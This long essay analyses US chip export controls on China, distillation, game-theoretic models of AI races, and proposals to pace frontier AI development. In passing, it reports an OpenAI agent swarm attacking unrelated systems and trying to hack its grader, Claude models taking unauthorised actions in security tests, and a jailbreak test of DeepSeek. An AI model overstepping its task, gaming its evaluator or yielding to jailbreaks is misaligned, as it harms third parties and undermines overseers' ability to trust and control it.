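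Sources disagree about how much of China's progress comes from distillation. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people who know the Chinese developers' work said it was only one factor, along with better engineering, algorithms and data. OpenAI and Anthropic have strengthened their safeguards against it, and Z.ai missed its November release date for GLM-5.5, a model of roughly 3 trillion parameters. A person familiar with the matter told The Business Times that the safeguards were part of the cause. If that is right, distillation matters a good deal to at least one leading company. But Z.ai released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, in November, so it can evidently still make progress.

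### What forecasters expected in 2022

In October 2022, Gwern feared a chain of bankruptcies in which each failed chip company would bring down the companies that depended on it. Engineers would scatter, and rebuilding the industry years later would mean almost starting over. He expected Chinese AI research to stagnate at the scale of Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, and to rely on "hand-me-down public models from the West".

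A month later, Gwern was so surprised that no rescue had come that he wrote a long comment explaining why Xi might have decided to accept defeat. He suggested that perhaps Xi had only ever seen companies and armies suffer from a lack of ordinary chips, and did not think AI mattered much. Then, on 13 December, Reuters reported that China was preparing a $143 billion package for its chip companies. Gwern added the news to his comment and said that if the companies could not survive with that much money, they did not deserve to.

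China's advanced chipmaking survived the controls. In August 2023, Huawei began selling a phone with a 7 nm processor made by SMIC, the company whose 14 nm production the United States had been trying to close. SMIC used older lithography machines and exposed the same layer several times, which is slower and spoils more chips. Seeing the controls coming also helped China. Allen had noted in 2022 that Chinese companies were buying far more chipmaking equipment than they needed, and that nobody yet knew how useful this stockpile would be.

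The forecast about AI research was less accurate. DeepSeek built R1 on V3, a model it trained on about 2,000 H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until the 2023 update. GLM-5.5 has about 40 times as many parameters as Chinchilla, though this overstates its advantage because large models today usually use only a fraction of their parameters at a time. Chinese developers now release the best models that anyone can download, reversing the earlier flow of models into China.

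Gwern was right that embargoes lose their force as the target adapts, and that Chinese laboratories would buy restricted chips on the grey market. Another participant in the same discussion gave China less than a 1% chance of having a world-leading chip factory by 2032, even with an all-out effort. Reuters reported in December 2025 that engineers in Shenzhen had built a prototype of the most advanced kind of lithography machine, but it had not yet produced a working chip.

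A milder prediction from 2022 was that the controls would slow Chinese AI by a few years. This is harder to judge, because it depends on how far Chinese AI would have advanced without them.

### How much compute each side has

In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in a large sample of the world's AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. The gap in new construction seems to be at least as wide. A Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to *Our latest work*, Epoch AI's running list of its findings.

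The difference in chip production is also large. In June 2025, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of American export controls, told Congress that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Outside estimates of Huawei's output were several times higher. Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped around 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026 alone, equal in processing power to 2 million H100s according to Epoch AI. Nvidia sells even more, so Huawei is far behind even if it has grown quickly since 2025.

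Smuggling narrows the gap a little. CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. ChinaTalk's count for that year was a million or more AI chips of all kinds. The smuggled chips were probably better than most of the others, so they may have mattered out of proportion to their number. None of these figures includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which are the subject of the newest rule. There seems to be no good public estimate of how many they rent.

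### Have the restrictions slowed China?

Chinese companies say they are short of chips, and their actions suggest the same. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek said in 2024 that his problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (Shen, 2026) reports that Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and stopped taking new subscriptions within four days because it lacked the compute to meet demand. Later that month, the company was looking for more Blackwell chips for K4, which would be much larger than K3, according to *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* (Chen, 2026).

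The shortage's effect is hard to see in the gap between the two countries' models, which averaged seven months up to the end of 2025 and is still somewhere between three and nine months. Four years of controls have not visibly widened the American lead, let alone extended it to the 18 to 24 months that McGuire, the former White House official, hoped for.

That does not prove that the controls failed. Without them, Chinese companies might have caught up completely or moved ahead, given how well they have done with a fraction of the chips. A steady gap in months could also hide a large difference in what each side could do alone, because the follower can learn from the leader. Distillation, published research and knowing that something is possible all help a company stay a few months behind, but do little to help it get in front. Still, I don't think the controls deserve credit for the whole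 gap, since American companies were already ahead in 2022.

One reason to expect less from chip controls is that better algorithms have accounted for most of the recent growth in what models can do, according to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. At ordinary efficiency, 30,000 H100s could perform 10^26 operations in a little over three months. A cluster of that size is expensive and hard to get in China, but it is within reach of a company like Alibaba, particularly if it can rent.

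However, Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers find better algorithms by running many experiments, most of which fail, and each one takes chips. As AI does more of the research, that work will take chips too. The controls may therefore affect the final training run less than any other part of the process. A company with few chips can copy a known method with fairly little compute, but it can test fewer new ones. Anthropic has long argued for strict export controls, so it has an interest in people believing that compute matters, though Kaplan's remark about algorithms goes against that interest.

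Moonshot's own expectations suggest that access to chips still matters a lot. People familiar with the company told The Business Times that the interval between its major releases, now about six months, could grow to a year or more if it lost all its overseas compute. If the interval grew to a year, each release brought the same improvement as before and American companies kept up their present pace, Moonshot would fall another six months behind each year. A six-month gap would become 18 months in two years. This rough calculation relies on an anonymous forecast and leaves out smuggling, Chinese chips, licences that Washington might grant and any new methods that Moonshot might find under pressure. Experts quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) expect the tighter rules to reduce access in the short term while giving Beijing another reason to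 speed up its own chip development.

The controls have probably delayed Chinese companies by some months and cost them a lot of money, but hurt them much less than forecasters expected in 2022. Losing rented chips would be harder on them than most earlier restrictions, because it would coincide with the new safeguards against distillation. Z.ai had hoped to release GLM-5.5 by the end of 2026, but the person familiar with its plans now thinks the November rule could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

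## In theory, does hostility make competitors take more risks?

The chip controls have slowed Chinese developers and given the two governments more reason to distrust each other. Both effects could change how carefully each side develops advanced AI. Researchers have studied this with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. In most of their models, hostility makes competitors take more risks. The models differ on whether a larger lead helps and whether fear of a disaster would make anyone more cautious. Their percentages follow from their assumptions and are not forecasts.

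### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute later published in a journal (2016), contains the best-known model. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s. The team with the highest score wins and switches on its AI, which works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

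For example, a team with capability 0.9 that chooses safety 0.6 scores 0.3. A rival with capability 0.7 can beat it by choosing a safety level just below 0.4, but then runs a risk of disaster of just over 60%. Whether the rival wants to do this depends on how much it minds losing. In the model, a team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

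At enmity 1, the weaker team gets nothing if it loses and about 0.4 if it overtakes, so it overtakes. At enmity 0.2, letting the careful leader win is worth 0.6 × 0.8, or 0.48, which is more than it gets from overtaking, so it prefers to lose. The leader can foresee this, so it has to cut its own safety to stay ahead only if its rival is hostile.

In the model, the teams end up at a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing only its own. Lower enmity always lowers the risk at this equilibrium, unless the risk is already zero. Cutting precautions gives a team a better chance of winning, but winning matters less to it when enmity is low. Cutting them also makes a disaster more likely in the cases where the team would have won anyway, and that drawback does not depend on enmity.

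The table gives the resulting risk of disaster for two teams whose capabilities are random numbers between 0 and 1.

| What the teams know | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows any team's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Each team knows only its own | 67% | 56% |
| Everyone knows both | 67% | 42% |

The top row is the easiest to check. Each team expects to win half the time, so cutting safety by 0.01 loses it 0.005 through extra disasters. The cut also raises its chance of winning by about 0.01, which is worth about 0.01 × s × e. At enmity 1, the gain equals the loss when s is 0.5. At enmity 0.5, the gain is no bigger than the loss even at complete safety, so neither team cuts safety.

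Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the race is more dangerous when teams know about capabilities than when they know nothing. A team has a reason to gamble if it knows it is weak, and to hurry if it knows its rival is close behind. At enmity 0.5 in the table, the race is safer when everyone knows both teams' capabilities than when each team knows only its own. The opposite is true at enmity 1 if capabilities range from 0 to 2, so that skill matters more than corner-cutting. The risk is then 42% when everyone knows both capabilities and 33% when each team knows only its own. Adding teams usually raises the risk, which reaches 83% with five teams, public capabilities between 0 and 1, and enmity 1.

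### What this means for chip controls

When capabilities are public, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If the lead is 0.3 and enmity is 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6. To overtake, the follower would have to set its own safety level just below 0.3, which would give it an expected value of 0.3. Letting the leader win is worth 0.6 × 0.5, also 0.3, so the follower gains nothing by lowering its safety level to overtake.

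Suppose the leader imposes chip controls that increase its lead to 0.4 but also raise enmity to 0.8. The leader's safety level falls to 0.5, and the risk of disaster rises from 40% to 50%, even though the lead has grown by a third. If enmity had risen only to 0.6, the safety level would have risen to about 0.67. In this model, controls reduce the risk only if they increase the lead by a larger proportion than they increase enmity.

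Nobody can measure enmity on this scale or say how large the American lead would be without the controls, so the formula cannot show whether the real controls have helped. It does imply that some lead is safer than a very close race, which is dangerous even between moderately hostile rivals. With a lead of 0.05 and enmity of 0.5, for example, safety is only 0.1.

Enmity in these models also covers more than dislike. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, point out that it can be high because two states are old rivals or because losing would do great harm. Even bitter rivals would not take great risks for a slightly better fighter jet. Chip controls could therefore raise enmity both by making Chinese leaders angrier at the United States and by persuading them that AI is so important that losing would be a catastrophe.

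### When the laggard can cause the disaster

In the 2013 model, the most capable team always wins when capabilities are public, so the laggard never switches on an AI. The laggard matters only as a threat to the leader, and that threat shrinks as the lead grows. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) drops the assumption that the most capable team always wins and reaches a different conclusion about the effect of a larger lead.

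Their model has two states that learn about a technology over time, partly by luck. In each period, a state can wait or deploy some version of the technology. A more powerful version gives the state a better chance of winning, but it also carries a greater risk of a disaster, which would hurt the two states alike. A state that understands the technology better can get the same performance at less risk, and a state with the highest level of knowledge can deploy with no risk. A state can therefore gain by waiting to learn more.

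A laggard has only a weak version of the technology, which it barely understands. If enmity is high and this version has a fair chance of working, the laggard gambles on it. A tie is then safer than a gap, because a laggard that has caught up can compete with a version that is as powerful as the leader's and that it understands better than its earlier one. If enmity is lower, or if the laggard's technology is so poor that a gamble would be hopeless, the laggard prefers to wait until it has caught up, and a gap is safer than a tie.

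So a wider gap raises the risk under high enmity and lowers it under low enmity, except when the rival is too far behind to try. The leader can make a dangerous gap worse, because if it expects the laggard to deploy recklessly, it has a reason to deploy first and end the race.

Chinese developers are only months behind, so their position is far from hopeless. If enmity is high, chip controls that merely keep China at that distance could hold the race in its most dangerous state, while controls that put China many years behind might move it out of that state. But the model is about using a technology to gain a decisive advantage, and a country with a good chatbot may be far from able to do that. Stafford and colleagues also warn against drawing general advice about gaps from their results. They note that third countries might make a race safer by helping either side. But more enmity never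 lowers the risk in their model, and they suggest that reducing it may work better than such help.

A second result is that safety research could make the whole race more dangerous. In one numerical example, with enmity at 0.3, both states immediately use their most powerful version if each attempt carries less than about a 17% risk of disaster. Above about 20%, neither state uses it until it has mastered the technology. Research that lowered the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore lead both states to start taking a risk they had been avoiding. This is less of a problem at higher enmity, because very hostile states would already be using the dangerous version, so making it safer would help.

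### How much a small advantage is worth

The 2013 model also leaves out luck, since the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the lower-scoring state some chance of winning, which depends on "decisiveness", or how strongly a better score improves a state's chance of winning. With a score advantage of 0.1, a state wins about 52% of the time at decisiveness 1, 73% at decisiveness 10 and 99% at decisiveness 50. The 2013 model is equivalent to setting decisiveness infinitely high.

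More decisive races are usually more dangerous because a small cut in safety gives a competitor a larger advantage. Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons. Nobody could tell how much extra effort would achieve, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing important results. By 1942, the estimates had narrowed and the American and British governments thought success was likely. The United States then spent heavily and went ahead with the first test although some of its physicists still worried that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere.

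Decisiveness also changes how knowing a rival's capabilities affects safety. Two states that learn each other's capabilities compete less if they find they are far apart, but cut safety sharply if they find they are close. When luck matters a lot, the first effect is stronger, so public knowledge is safer than private knowledge. In a simulation with enmity at 0.9, private knowledge became safer at decisiveness 6, where a score advantage of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning.

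The missile race of the 1950s is their example of dangerous secrecy. In 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles as fast as it could. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. If the Americans had known the true number, they might have built fewer. These cases illustrate the model but do not test it, because they were chosen to fit it. The missile race was also mostly about building more of a known weapon rather than being the first to build a new one.

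The United States and China each know quite a lot about the other's released AI models but much less about what the other's companies are running internally. An intelligence explosion could make the race more decisive, and by this reasoning that would make it more dangerous for each side to know that the other was close.

### Would fear of disaster hold anyone back?

Three models from 2026 give three different answers on whether both sides will slow down if the possible disaster is bad enough.

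Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that hostility does not make competitors take more risks. In Tan's model, two states can each deploy AGI. The first to do so takes the whole prize if the AI is aligned, but both states suffer equally if it is not. The expected harm from a disaster is the same whether a state leads or follows, so it cancels out when the state decides whether to go first.

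Suppose there is an 80% chance that the AI is aligned, deploying it costs 10, and each state would lose 100 in a disaster. A state will deploy once the prize is worth 12.5, but it loses on average unless the prize is worth at least 37.5. Tan calls the range in between the "suicide region". If each state would lose 1,000 instead, a state still deploys at 12.5, but the break-even point rises to 262.5. A worse disaster therefore widens the suicide region without slowing the race.

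The result depends on the assumption that if one state holds back, the other deploys an equally unsafe AI anyway, so restraint cannot make a disaster less likely. Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, in which a state that does not strike first can expect to survive. He also mentions a model by Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon of the RAND think tank, in which restraint can last if the harm from misalignment would outweigh the gain from going first. Tan says their model covers the choice before a race has begun, while his covers a race already under way.

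Distrust makes the problem worse. Suppose a state thinks its own AI has an 80% chance of being aligned and its rival's only 70%. If a disaster costs 100, going first now brings an extra benefit of 10 from blocking the rival's AI. That covers the whole cost of deployment, so the state would deploy an AI that was worth nothing to it. Both states can believe this about each other, and hostile states are especially likely to. Sharing the prize reduces the problem. In the original example, guaranteeing the loser 40% of the prize would delay deployment until it was worth the risk to the two states together. This is similar to lowering enmity, since each state has less to fear from losing.

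Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that fear can work. Each state either races towards superintelligence, with a 15% chance of disaster if it wins, or pauses, which removes the danger from its own AI. A disaster can be much worse than losing. Their formulas give two thresholds for equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race with fairly little luck:

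- If a disaster is less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good, both states race.
- Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, they may both race or both pause. Each will pause if it trusts the other to do the same.
- Above about 8.9 times, each pauses whatever the other does.

If the loser would keep 30% of the value of winning, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9, so two less hostile states would stop at a lower level of fear.

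A lead has a mixed effect in this model. If one state has enough of an advantage to win 88% of the time when both make the same choice, it will pause alone once a disaster is about 1.4 times as bad as winning is good, because it will probably win anyway. The laggard will not pause until that ratio reaches about 3.6. Between those ratios, only the laggard races, and the overall risk of disaster is about 6%. That is better than the 15% when both race, but two equal states that trusted each other could both pause and face no risk. So chip controls that widened the gap might prevent the worst outcome, in which both race, while making a mutual pause harder to achieve.

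Roussel and colleagues' treatment of disaster is closer to the 2013 model's than it looks, although they present it as a departure. Enmity in the 2013 model measures how bad a rival's victory is compared with a disaster, so greater fear of disaster lowers enmity. If losing wipes out the whole value of winning, and a disaster is three times as bad as winning is good, enmity is only 0.25. Two governments that detest each other could still have low enmity in this sense. In both models, unlike in Tan's, a state's restraint can reduce the danger.

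The third answer is that it depends on how large the risk is. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies that can change speed at any time, and say that the results might also apply to the United States and China. In the model, safety research advances steadily, and whenever the more capable company gets ahead of it, both companies risk a disaster that would end their profits. The companies race when the risk is low and keep pace with safety research when it is high. When the risk is in between, either pattern can last, depending on what each company expects of the other.

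Their key assumption is that rivals see each other's progress and respond to it. A company that slows down can hope its rival will slow down too, and one that speeds up may set off a race that leaves it worse off. If new capabilities stay hidden until release, a company that cheats by speeding up can build a lead before anyone reacts. In the middle range of risk, pacing then lasts only if the delay before release is short enough. This is almost the reverse of the 2013 result about information, because the teams in that model choose only once and cannot reward or punish each other.

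Surprisingly, the model also implies that pacing can be easier to sustain when rivals do each other more harm. Suppose the risk is constant whenever capabilities are ahead of safety, a company's own progress raises its profits at rate 2, and safety research moves at half the maximum speed of AI development. If a rival's progress lowers profits at rate 1, pacing can last when the risk is at least 0.5 per unit of time. If it lowers profits at rate 1.5, pacing can last when the risk is at least 0.25. Companies that hurt each other more gain less from racing together, so they have more reason to hold back together. Lost profit is only a rough counterpart to enmity, but the result shows that more enmity does not always mean more risk when competitors watch each other and respond.

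For most of the period before AGI, Fudenberg and Koh's assumptions seem closer to the truth than Tan's. Companies release new models every few months, rivals test them within days, and there is time to respond. Tan's assumptions fit better if one government becomes convinced the other is about to deploy something decisive. The two governments could then suddenly stop restraining each other, even if the danger had not changed.

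### What the models leave out

Nearly all of these models treat a country as one person with one set of aims. Roussel and colleagues admit this is a serious simplification. An American president, for example, faces an election every four years and may gain from a policy that makes the country less safe in the long run. The models also treat hostility as fixed before the race begins, although the chip controls are clearly a move in the race and may change how hostile the two countries are.

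*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three AI companies competing during the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If they race, the period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Both figures come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the results are only as reliable as that scenario. A common speed limit set to maximise the companies' joint payoff would lengthen the period to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to 6%. If only one company slowed to that pace, the chance would still be 57%. If all the companies raced, it would be 53% with two companies and 81% with four.

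None of this requires hostility between countries. Better relations between the US and China could leave the race among American companies almost unchanged, which matters if Ó hÉigeartaigh is right that the race to AGI is mainly among those companies. Extra safety work alone helps less than one might hope. In Gan's model, when every company has to spend 25% of its compute on safety instead of 5%, companies also put more into making their AI systems stronger, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 54%.

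The models mostly assume that safety work slows a developer down. Some of it does, such as months of testing before a release. Other safety work improves the product, since customers want an AI that follows instructions and does not invent things. In the 2013 model, if each unit of safety reduced a team's performance by half as much, the leader could choose twice as much safety with the same lead, up to the maximum. At enmity 1 with public capabilities, the risk of disaster for two teams would fall from 67% to 42%, the same as if enmity had halved.

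## Would a larger American lead make advanced AI safer?

In the 2013 model, a larger lead can lower the risk because the leader uses the lead for safety, but a real company might use it to build a more powerful AI sooner. The argument that chip controls improve safety therefore depends on what American developers would do with extra time. Their behaviour in 2026 gives some evidence of this.

### Three claims from 2022

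The LessWrong poster who wrote of "an era of open hostilities" also explained why the chip rules might reduce existential risk. The case rested on three claims, all of which the poster believed at the time:

- Alignment is more likely to succeed if American groups build AGI, because some influential people in the United States take alignment seriously and almost nobody in China does.
- Slowing China is good, either because it makes the United States more likely to reach AGI first or because it leaves more time for alignment work and for that work to spread to China.
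- Export bans on compute can slow China.

The claim about export bans has held up fairly well, although the delay looks more like months than the few years the poster thought plausible. In the claim about who takes alignment seriously, the poster had been thinking of OpenAI and Google's DeepMind, which openly worried about existential risk and spent money on safety, and knew of no major Chinese group that did the same. The poster later wrote "I was wrong that nobody in China takes alignment seriously!" and gave the example of Brian Tse's organisation, Concordia Consulting, now called Concordia AI. Earlier, in 2019, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence had published principles that encouraged research on the risks of AGI and superintelligence and called for avoiding a "malicious AI race".

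If alignment research can spread to China, bad relations may slow its spread. The poster concluded that American policy "seems harmful" to the extent that it has this effect. Another commenter was nervous about spreading the message, because explaining alignment to Chinese officials means explaining how powerful AGI could be, and they might believe only that part. The commenter thought this had already happened with the American programmer John Carmack.

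The poster thought the best argument against the controls was that a ban slows China once, then gives Chinese companies years of practice at doing without American chips. If the most dangerous period comes later, the United States may have nothing left to withhold, or to offer in return for safety standards. Moonshot still expects to suffer badly if it loses its rented chips, so the United States has not lost its leverage yet, but it has less to bargain with each time a Chinese chip replaces an American one.

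Slowing China gives the world more time for alignment work only if American developers respond to their larger lead by slowing down too. American companies are ahead, and the controls do not slow them, so the first AGI will arrive no later than it would have without the controls.

### Spending the lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a country with a comfortable lead can use part of it to work on safety. If it is two years ahead and finds an alignment problem that takes six months to fix, it can fix the problem and still be 18 months ahead. A country with a three-month lead would have to choose between fixing the problem and staying in front. Aschenbrenner also wrote that "the free world's very survival will be at stake" in the race to AGI, a passage that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote in *Against racing to AGI* (2025).

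Anthropic made a similar case in May 2026, in a paper with two scenarios for 2028. It argued that democracies had to lead in AI and already had a large advantage in compute, which they mainly needed not to waste. The newsletter ChinAI, in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, objected to the assumption that everything would be decided within two years. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned in January 2025 that transformative AI would arrive in 2026 or 2027, and now the date was 2028. A forecast can be off by a year or two and still be roughly right, but if the decisive period keeps moving, a country that uses up its leverage to be ahead today may not be ahead when that period arrives.

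Semafor summarised Amodei's essay of January 2026 as saying that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies, yet carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. By September, he had decided that the whole industry was moving too fast. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, including Hugging Face's, and tried to hack the program that was grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei worried that in six to 12 months, a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

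He proposed that companies slow down enough for safety work to keep up, in three steps:

- Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Some of this would be legally difficult for competitors to do without government support.
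- The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify that everyone complies.

Amodei thinks that even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it for alignment. He did not think so in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. Studying their alignment then would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By this reasoning, extra time is much more useful late than early, which supports the 2022 worry about using up American leverage too soon.

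Amodei still opposes a pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in late November, he calls one "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He wants the United States to seek coordination with China on safety while keeping the export controls. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), agrees with Amodei's answer to people who object that China will not wait, which is that the United States has other ways to hold China back, such as the three chip bills now before Congress, and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

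Amodei would like up to two years of pacing, but he says that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Unless China slowed down too, a single year of pacing would use up that entire lead.

### What six weeks buys

The November essay also described a practical test of the argument. Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights, according to the passage StanislavKrym (2026) reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. No incident had forced the decision. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

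*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the AI Futures Project modelled the effect and estimated that dangerous capabilities would arrive a median of only two to three days later. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay. The delay is small because Anthropic did not stop its other research. Its staff and existing models can keep looking for better methods during the six weeks, and the next training run can use what they find.

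Anthropic also said that, as an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. Amodei suggests that a law should start with a wait of 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much such waits would delay superintelligence.

| Measure | Lifland's estimate | Gould and Bostock's estimate |
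|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities 2–3 days later | – |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research about 2 weeks later | Superintelligence 37 days later |
| 60-day wait | About 2 months later for a wait of 60 to 90 days | Superintelligence 126 days later |

The two sets of estimates agree fairly well, but they come from the same model, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Waiting periods work better than the training delay because they affect every generation of AI, but the delay they produce is still far short of a year or two. If the effect grew in proportion to the wait, which it may not, a one-year delay would need a waiting period of nearly six months.

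Some critics found the offer almost insulting. The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's proposal to slowing down to 50. After reading about the 14 days, Häggström wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that he should have said 85 rather than 50.

Lifland was politer but disagreed with Amodei on a more basic question, how hard alignment is. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and the United States is nowhere near that far ahead of China. If he is right, no realistic set of export controls could produce a long enough lead, and the two countries would have to slow down together. If Amodei is right that slowing down for a year or two would help a great deal, a larger lead could provide much of that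 time.

### Whose lead is it?

The American lead over China is the lead held by whichever American company is in front. If Anthropic waits six weeks and OpenAI does not, Anthropic gives up part of its own lead, but the United States stays about as far ahead of China as before, and the first dangerous system arrives at about the same time.

Export controls widen the gap between American and Chinese companies but don't change the gaps among American companies, which are usually smaller. An American company might be nine months ahead of Moonshot and still have a reason to cut a two-month safety test, because another American company is six weeks behind it. A larger lead over China would make it safer for the US government to slow all American companies at once, but the government would have to choose to do that.

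In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. They wrote that companies and countries are under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked only for the option to slow down and did not call for an actual slowdown.

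After Claude models took unauthorised actions during security tests, Anthropic paused some training and moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). The reassigned teams had to meet security criteria before returning to product work. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that this was a good first step, but that the world needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". He added that serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing.

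Others doubt that the leader should decide. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition can lead to a race to the bottom. But he points out that Anthropic was winning that race when Amodei proposed to slow it, and was about to sell its shares to the public. A slowdown that keeps companies in their current order suits the one in first place. This is a reason to want outsiders to set the pace, though it does not make the proposal wrong, and Anthropic did lose something by the delay.

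The evidence on whether leaders use their lead to improve safety is mixed. At least one has voluntarily given up some of its lead for safety. By its own account it gave up a lot, but this was very little compared with what either Amodei or his critics think the problem needs.

### Are American developers more careful?

A larger American lead would also help if American companies were more careful than Chinese ones, even if they never slowed down. Some evidence suggests they are, at least in preventing misuse. Anthropic's May paper cites a test by the US government's CAISI in which DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards. The American models in the comparison complied with 8%, according to the blog gu-log (2026), which summarised the paper. Anthropic also cites an independent assessment which found that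 Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 refused requests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons less often than leading American models did.

The gap on the DeepSeek test is very large, but the model tested came out in May 2025, and DeepSeek has released stronger ones since. Anthropic also chose these results for a paper arguing that its Chinese competitors should have fewer chips. The results are still useful evidence, especially together with the fact that the leading Chinese models are open-weight. Users can train the safeguards out of such a model, and its developer cannot withdraw it if someone discovers a dangerous ability.

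The LessWrong poster, though, was worried about a different part of safety from refusing bad requests. A model that refuses to help with a weapon may still ignore its developer's intentions when it works alone on a long task. The incidents that convinced Amodei to call for slower progress happened at American companies, including his own. American developers have the most capable models and use them in the most ambitious ways, so they are likely to encounter such problems first. The United States could therefore be creating the greater danger even though it has better safety practices.

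The American companies have been fairly good at letting other people see their failures. Rendall and colleagues record that OpenAI published a technical report on the Hugging Face incident and that METR, an outside evaluator, published its own investigation. Anthropic has since begun working with evaluators inside the company. This openness also helps Chinese developers, who can learn from an American accident without repeating it.

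The 2022 claim that Americans take alignment more seriously therefore seems right about the leading companies' protections against misuse, and is probably right about how much outsiders can see. It is much less clear that an American AGI would be aligned. Rendall and colleagues point out that states are likely to want AI that serves their own interests, and that success in aligning one system may make companies and governments complacent about the next.

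### What precautions cost

Opponents of AI regulation in the United States often argue that safety rules would make the country lose the AI race to China. The blogger Scott Alexander tried to quantify this effect in his 2025 Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. At the time, the main American proposals would have required the largest companies to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test whether their models could help cause mass casualties.

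Alexander estimated that such tests might cost a company $25 million, about a thousandth of the $25 billion or more needed to train a model like GPT-6. People at AI companies told him that the burden was mostly staff, complexity and delay, and suggested a figure of 1% of training costs. He allowed another 1% for a later round of rules, such as outside audits. He put the American advantage in compute at ten to one. After spending 2% on compliance, an American company that could have trained a model ten times as large as China's best could still train one about 9.8 times as large.

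He also thought that a tenfold advantage in compute amounted to a lead of one to two years, so going from a 10-fold to a 9.8-fold advantage would shorten the American lead by roughly three to six days. Even if he underestimated the burden by a factor of ten, the rules would shorten it by only a month or two. Selling China advanced chips would shorten it far more. Alexander cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, in which large chip sales would leave the United States with about twice China's compute, instead of 10 to 30 times as much.

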